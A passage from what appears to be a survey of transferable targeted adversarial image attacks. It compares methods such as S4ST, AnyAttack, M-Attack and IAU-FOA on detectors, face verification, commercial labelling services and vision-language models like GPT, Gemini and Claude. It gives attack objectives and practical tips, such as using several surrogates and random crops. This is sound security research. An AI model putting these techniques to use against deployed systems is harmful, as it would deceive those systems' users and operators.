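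Liu and colleagues tested iterative attacks on object detectors trained on COCO, a dataset with its own labels. They perturbed 1,000 images towards ImageNet's "Model T" class and counted how often a detector found at least one car. The three detectors found a car in 9% to 10% of the clean images.

| Detector | CFM | SASD-WS | S4ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 19.1% | 19.6% | 37.5% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 43.2% | 44.0% | 59.5% |
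| Mask2Former | 41.1% | 48.0% | 65.3% |

Detectors trained on COCO offer a rough test of whether overlap with the victims' training images inflates the results of SASD-WS, which retrains its surrogate on ImageNet. On ImageNet victims, SASD-WS and CFM had the same average success rate, about 71.5%. If SASD-WS had succeeded largely because of the overlap, it should have fallen behind CFM on the COCO detectors. Instead, it matched CFM on two and led by 7 points on the third. S4ST's lead over SASD-WS did grow on these detectors, but so did its lead over CFM, so overlap is a poor explanation.

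One target label isn't enough to support a firm conclusion, and detectors usually start from ImageNet weights too. "Car" and "Model T" are also close in meaning, so the attack didn't have to transfer between very different concepts.

Results on face verification show more directly that shared data help. The surrogate had learned from a collection called MS1M. Two of the victims had also learned from MS1M and the other two from different face collections. The attacker altered a photograph of one person so that the victim would match it to another, which makes this a targeted attack. Success lowers the AUC, here the probability that a genuine pair of photographs looks more alike to the victim than an attacked pair of different people. S4ST's scaling step, used alone, had these effects:

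| Victim | Training collection | AUC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | WebFace | 0.94 → 0.58 |
| FaceNet | VGGFace2 | 0.97 → 0.63 |
| ArcFace | MS1M | 0.98 → 0.40 |
| MobileFaceNet | MS1M | 0.96 → 0.53 |

The two victims trained on MS1M, the same collection as the surrogate, lost about 0.5 on average, while the two FaceNets lost 0.35. All 11 attacks in the comparison damaged both MS1M victims more than either FaceNet. Architecture may explain part of this, since the ArcFace victim is a smaller relative of the surrogate, but MobileFaceNet has a different design and still lost more than either FaceNet. Most likely, shared data make an attack stronger but are not necessary for it.

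On chest X-rays, a difference in pretraining mattered less. Liu and colleagues used a DenseNet-121 surrogate pretrained on ImageNet and tried to make victim models predict an enlarged heart. S4ST lowered the AUC by 0.41 both on a DenseNet-121 pretrained on X-rays and on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. All three networks presumably then learned the diseases from the same labelled X-rays, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a hospital whose labelled data are private. It is also based on only 33 images of real cases.

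### Data hidden in the surrogate's weights

Two attackers want to fool an ImageNet classifier. One downloads a ResNet-50 and 50,000 ImageNet photographs to train a generator, and the other downloads only the ResNet-50. The second attack is data-free by the usual definition, even though the ResNet-50 was trained on about 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs that the victim was also trained on. Through the ResNet-50's weights, the second attacker benefits from nearly all the data that the first one has.

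On this view, S4ST's success shows that an attacker whose surrogate was trained on the victim's data gains little from also having some of those images, not that the attacker can do without the data altogether. This would also explain why TTP works nearly as well with paintings. The universal patterns that Zhao and colleagues made from a grey image, using only a surrogate's weights, also support this view.

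The surrogate's weights also reflect the victim's labels. ImageNet's "street sign" category is defined by the photographs that happened to receive that label, and a surrogate trained on those photographs learns the same boundaries and accidental regularities as the victim. An outsider attacking a private classifier may not know which categories it has. Huan and colleagues found that an ordinary momentum attack barely raised the error rate of a victim that its owner had adapted to CIFAR-10, which fits this objection.

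I think this objection is right about what the ImageNet experiments can show, though it doesn't follow that transfer depends on identical training data.

Liu and colleagues reply that overlap with the victim's data doesn't inflate the results, because models trained on different photographs of the everyday world organise images in similar ways. They compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, and with DINOv2, which learned without labels. Images that were close neighbours in one network's representation tended to be neighbours in the others.

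That makes transfer between datasets plausible, but it measures how networks respond to clean images, not whether a targeted attack succeeds. Very large image collections probably also contain many pictures like those in ImageNet. The face results are stronger evidence for the reply, because those attacks substantially damaged victims trained on other collections.

A September 2026 study of 60 deepfake detectors supports the view that overlap inflates the results. It found that attacks transferred better between detectors that shared training data or a backbone, the pretrained network on which a detector is built. But a detector that answers only "real" or "fake" can give only one wrong answer, so these attacks are closer to untargeted transfer than to targeting one label out of a thousand.

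The two positions are compatible, since shared features can make transfer possible while shared data make it more frequent. If the victim classifies everyday photographs, an attacker can easily download a surrogate trained on similar images, so ImageNet success rates are a reasonable guide even if the surrogate's weights encode that data. Those rates are probably far too high for victims that classify private scans or use an unusual set of labels, and CD-MTA's rates on other datasets may be a better estimate.

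PGA, an attack presented at CVPR 2026, does not use a pretrained surrogate, so it avoids relying on the hidden data used to train one. It needs a few thousand unlabelled images instead. Without labels, an attacker would also need at least a picture of the target to specify which mistake they want the model to make.

A more direct test would change only the overlap between the surrogate's training data and the victim's. Researchers could split ImageNet into two halves with the same labels but no photographs in common, train a surrogate on one half, and train several victims of identical design on each half. The difference in targeted success between the two groups would measure the effect of sharing photographs. Repeating the test with halves that contain different classes would show how much sharing labels contributes to targeted success. Running both S4ST and a generator such as M3D would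 show which kind of attack depends more on the overlap.

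## Whether the results hold on commercial services and vision-language models

In tests on commercial services, the surrogate and victim models may have been trained on similar images, but researchers did not choose the overlap. These services are also hard to study because providers can change a model without notice, and researchers have to decide what counts as the target label when the service's output doesn't use their labels.

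### Three image-labelling services

Google Cloud Vision, Microsoft's Azure and Baidu each return a list of labels for any image. Liu and colleagues perturbed 100 photographs towards five labels (street sign, goose, parachute, hippopotamus and cannon) and sent the resulting 500 images per attack to each service. The targeted success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Google | Azure | Baidu | Average |
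|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4ST, several surrogates | 86.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 91.7 |
| S4ST | 55.0 | 66.8 | 87.0 | 69.6 |
| SASD-WS | 51.0 | 65.0 | 89.0 | 68.3 |
| CFM | 39.0 | 58.6 | 85.0 | 60.9 |

S4ST and SASD-WS differ by 1.3 points, although only SASD-WS uses extra images. The standard error of that difference would be 1.7 points if the 1,500 results behind each average were independent. They may not be, because each photograph appears 15 times, and one that is easy to get labelled as a goose on Azure may be easy on Baidu too. In the worst case, where all 15 attempts with a photograph succeed or fail together, the standard error would be about 6.5 points. The difference is smaller than the standard error in both cases, so this comparison doesn't show that either attack is better.

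The 22-point gain from using several surrogates is about four standard errors even in the worst case. S4ST's 8.7-point lead over CFM is five standard errors if the answers are independent, but only 1.3 in the worst case, so this test alone isn't enough to establish that S4ST is better.

The scores also depend on what counts as a hit. An attack succeeds if the target or an accepted equivalent appears anywhere among the labels the service returns, even if the original object is also there. Most of the equivalents are reasonable, such as "paragliding" for parachute, but for Google, "snout" counts as a hippopotamus and "ducks" as a goose. Google might well return "snout" for an unaltered photograph of a dog. Liu and colleagues checked clean images only on Baidu, where the success rate was 0%, so some of the hits on Google may have nothing to do with the attack. This affects the comparison between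 attacks less than the rates themselves, because every attack used the same list of equivalents.

A single label can also shift an average considerably. SASD-WS produced "street sign" or an equivalent for 79% of images on Baidu and 39% on Azure, but only 2% on Google, where even "sign" would have counted as a match. Excluding that label would raise its Google average from 51% to 63%.

### Four vision-language models

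A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. Liu and colleagues ran the same test on GLM-4V Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are online services, and on Janus Pro 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B, whose weights are public. Averaged over the five labels, the success rates were:

| Attack | GLM-4V Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Janus Pro 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
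| S4ST, several surrogates | 89.8 | 69.8 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 83.8 |
| SASD-WS | 69.6 | 42.0 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 61.4 |
| S4ST | 68.2 | 37.8 | 59.8 | 67.0 | 58.2 |
| CFM | 56.8 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 55.8 | 46.0 |

This time SASD-WS is ahead of S4ST on every model. The average gap of 3.2 points is about two standard errors if all 2,000 answers are independent, and less than half a standard error in the worst case. Half of the gap comes from the parachute label. The reversal is too small to show that retraining the surrogate works better on these models. The evidence that CFM does worse than S4ST is much stronger, because S4ST beat it in all 20 combinations of model and label.

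Like the tests on COCO detectors, these results suggest that sharing ImageNet data with the victim models isn't the main reason SASD-WS succeeds. It matched CFM on ImageNet classifiers, but beat it by 7 points on the labelling services and 15 on the vision-language models. It also closed its gap with S4ST.

The absolute rates depend on the prompt, which required the model to describe the image and then pick one of six options: the true label, the target label and four random ImageNet labels. Listing the target can overstate the danger, because an ordinary user wouldn't suggest it to the model. If the perturbation makes the image hard to recognise, the model may also pick the target by chance.

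On clean images, Qwen3-VL never chose the target and chose the true label 99% of the time. This rules out a general bias towards the target, but it doesn't show whether models guess when an image is damaged. A better control would be an equally strong perturbation aimed at a label outside the six options. Guessing is probably uncommon, though, because CFM's "street sign" images succeeded on Gemini only 14% of the time, less than the one in six expected from random guessing.

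The prompt can also make a partial success count as a failure. Given a photograph of a snake perturbed towards "cannon", Qwen3-VL described a frog in front of a military cannon but then chose "tailed frog".

### A generator trained on 400 million images

Vision-language models have no fixed list of labels, so many attacks on them use a picture as the target. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a perturbation generator that can use any picture as the target. They trained it on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, without the captions.

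The surrogate is a frozen CLIP image encoder $E$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. For each target picture $x_i$ in a batch of $n$, the generator $F$ receives $z_i = E(x_i)$ and outputs a perturbation. The training program adds this perturbation to an unrelated picture $r_i$ and encodes the result, which gives $z'_i = E(r_i + F(z_i))$. The generator then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z'_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z'_j/\tau)}.$$

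The loss is small when, in CLIP's encoding, each target is more similar to its own altered picture than to the other altered pictures. Because the carrier picture $r_i$ is random, the perturbation has to work on almost any image. Pretraining took 520,000 steps on three GPUs, each processing 600 images per step, for a total of about 940 million images, counting repeats. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator on a smaller dataset, using two more networks as auxiliary surrogates.

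AnyAttack tests its method on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, using 100 target images from COCO and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each model received an altered image and the target's caption, and rated the caption as highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant. Either of the first two ratings counted as a success. AnyAttack succeeded 31% of the time on Gemini and 38% on GPT-4o mini. AttackVLM, an older attack that optimises each image on one CLIP encoder, reached at most 2%, so the models rarely rated an unrelated caption as relevant.

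SASD-WS scored up to 5% on Gemini and 28% on GPT-4o mini. With 100 images, the ten-point gap on GPT-4o mini is only 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the gap on Gemini is far too large for that.

The same attack on the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, succeeded 42% of the time in Liu and colleagues' test, but the tasks were very different. Liu and colleagues used five ImageNet labels that the surrogate had learned, and gave Gemini a list of options. Zhang and colleagues used everyday scenes, replaced the attack's usual loss with a feature-matching one, and asked about a whole caption. Comparing success rates from different papers is therefore almost meaningless, even when the victim model is the same.

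*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (CCS 2025) also combines CLIP with extra images, but trains a single universal perturbation on public data. It is data-dependent by the definition used here, but it doesn't need the victim's training set, so an attack can use extra images without data leakage.

### Optimising each image on public encoders

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, train nothing. Their attack, M-Attack, optimises each image on three public CLIP encoders $E_1, E_2, E_3$ so that it resembles a target picture $x_t$:

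$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{c,c'}\Big[\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\big(E_j(c(x')),\,E_j(c'(x_t))\big)\Big].$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are random crops, enlarged to full size. Cropping the image under attack was essential. Without any cropping, the altered image came closest to the target on the surrogates but transferred worst, which suggests overfitting. S4ST also enlarges random crops, so the same operation helps against both classifiers and vision-language models.

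M-Attack does need a picture of the target, so strictly it uses one auxiliary image. That is a long way from 400 million.

Li and colleagues tested both attacks on the same victims. Each victim described the altered image and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. Their main results count a score of 0.3 as success, but the rating instructions define 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme with different descriptions. A score of 0.5 requires the same subject, and 0.8 also requires closely related descriptions. On 1,000 images, the success rates in per cent were:

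| Threshold | Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | M-Attack | 86.8 | 76.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.3 | AnyAttack | 41.9 | 31.4 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | M-Attack | 61.4 | 44.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | AnyAttack | 8.2 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | M-Attack | 23.4 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | AnyAttack | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

M-Attack far outperforms AnyAttack on GPT-4o and Gemini, and its advantage grows at higher thresholds. AnyAttack's perturbations apparently convey a general theme more often than a particular subject. On Claude 3.5, the two attacks perform about equally at the lower thresholds, and neither works well.

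The "over 90%" in the paper's full title comes from a test with 100 images and the 0.3 threshold, in which M-Attack scored 95% on GPT-4o. The rate is 61% when the test uses 1,000 images and requires both descriptions to have the same subject.

M-Attack isn't strictly black-box either, because Li and colleagues compared crop sizes and step sizes on the commercial models themselves. They used a smaller step for Claude 3.5 because it worked better there. But tuning is unlikely to explain the 53-point gap on GPT-4o, since most of the settings they tried scored well on that model.

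### Tests on models from 2026

Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 all have successors, so those success rates are for models that most people no longer use. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, using 1,000 image pairs, a budget of 16/255 and the 0.5 threshold.

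The paper's own attack, IAU-FOA, builds on M-Attack. It matches the two pictures as wholes, then groups the features of small patches into ten clusters per picture and pairs similar clusters. Clusters with no good counterpart count for less, so the attack doesn't force a match between unrelated patches, such as sky and a dog's ear. It also varies the brightness and colour balance at each step. MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method on average, combines features from several kinds of encoder.

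| Victim | AnyAttack | M-Attack | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5% | 21.9% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.4% | 31.2% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 30.9% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8% | 42.5% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | 53.5% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | not tested | 31.5% | 61.4% |
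| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | not tested | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | not tested | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The last three rows come from a further test in August 2026. That test also included two other versions of GPT-5.6, which had slightly lower rates. Per-image optimisation still works on recent commercial models.

AnyAttack may succeed more often than its figures here indicate. Its average rate of 0.6% is well below the 5% to 8% that Li and colleagues measured at the same threshold on older models, and its rate on six open models was only 1.2%. Jia and colleagues say they gave nearly all the older attacks the same five surrogates, but it is unclear how they did this for AnyAttack, whose generator has to be trained on its surrogates. Even if AnyAttack's true rate were ten times higher, it would still be far below M-Attack's.

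Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate fell from 61% on GPT-4o to 28.5% on GPT-5.5, even though the later test used two more surrogates. But it rose from 5.5% on Claude 3.5 to 53.5% on Opus 4.8. The extra surrogates and different image pairs may account for part of this rise.

All these rates drop sharply under a stricter standard. An attacker can often make a current model report the wrong subject, but can much less often control the description closely. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) used a threshold of 0.8 and found that M-Attack succeeded on 22.4% of images on GPT-4o, close to the original 23.4%. M-Attack succeeded on 2.1% on GPT-5.4, and on 9.3% and 13.2% on two recent Claude models. The paper's own attack reached 17.7% on GPT-5.4 and 25% to 31% on the recent Gemini and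 Claude models.

Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't seem to protect it much from these attacks. M-Attack's success rate was 94% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 95% on GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning happens in text, after the same kind of vision component has already misread the image. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also remain vulnerable.

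Filtering the image before it reaches the model helps more. On the six models from the main test, JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's average from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a network designed to remove perturbations lowered it to 58.7%.

The 85.5% comes from only 100 pairs per model. On the full 1,000 pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0%. MPCAttack also fell by about ten points, from 69.0% to 58.9%, which suggests that the scores dropped because the small set was easier, rather than because Jia and colleagues had chosen IAU-FOA's settings by testing on 100 pairs and the same six victims. A sample of 100 images can evidently be off by ten points on six models at once, so the larger estimate of the error in the tests by Liu and colleagues is safer.

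IAU-FOA averaged 16 points more than MPCAttack on the six models used to choose its settings and 21.5 points more on the five models from August, so tuning doesn't explain its lead either.

### More surrogates or more images

An ablation by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the value of extra images than the comparison between AnyAttack and M-Attack, which differ in too many ways. It compares their generator, with and without the two auxiliary surrogates, against SU, a per-image attack run on the same CLIP encoder. The first three victims are other CLIP encoders, scored by the average rate at which they matched the altered image with the target's caption. The last column is accuracy on a task that combines images and text.

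| Attack | Pretraining images | Surrogates | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14, higher resolution | Image-and-text task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | none | 1 | 20.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| AnyAttack | 400 million | 1 | 22.6 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 17.5 |
| AnyAttack | 400 million | 3 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 27.1 | 44.8 |

Replacing SU with a generator pretrained on 400 million images gained 2 to 5 points, while adding two surrogates gained 3 to 27. SU is a fairly weak per-image attack by current standards, so a stronger one might have matched the single-surrogate generator.

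On Gemini and GPT-4o mini, Zhang and colleagues tested only the version of AnyAttack with three surrogates, while SU had one. Much of AnyAttack's lead over SU on those services probably came from the additional surrogates.

Using several surrogates also takes more computation per step, and that could explain part of the gain. The ten-copy version of S4ST described earlier, which uses a single surrogate, gives an idea of how much on ImageNet victims:

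| S4ST with | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Ten robust victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| one surrogate, one copy | 92.3% | 73.8% | 46.1% |
| one surrogate, ten copies | 95.8% | 83.7% | 57.0% |
| several surrogates | 98.6% | 92.5% | 59.7% |

Ten copies gave about half the improvement on ordinary networks and four-fifths on the robust victims. An attacker with only one suitable surrogate can therefore get much of the benefit by spending more time on each image. Liu and colleagues did not try the ten-copy version on commercial services, so it is unknown how much of the 22-point gain there comes from computation.

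Adding surrogates may also give an attack indirect access to the data they were trained on. M-Attack's third encoder was trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion images, and removing it cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini 2.0. That encoder is also larger than the others and divides the image into smaller patches, so its training data may not explain the drop.

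The other two encoders are easier to compare because both are standard CLIP models trained on the same images and differ mainly in patch size. Removing the one with larger patches cut success on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%, so it helped a lot there even though it added no new training images. Removing it made almost no difference on GPT-4o or Gemini, and Li and colleagues found no combination of encoders that was best for every victim. An attacker who can't test on the victim therefore has good reason to use several different surrogates.
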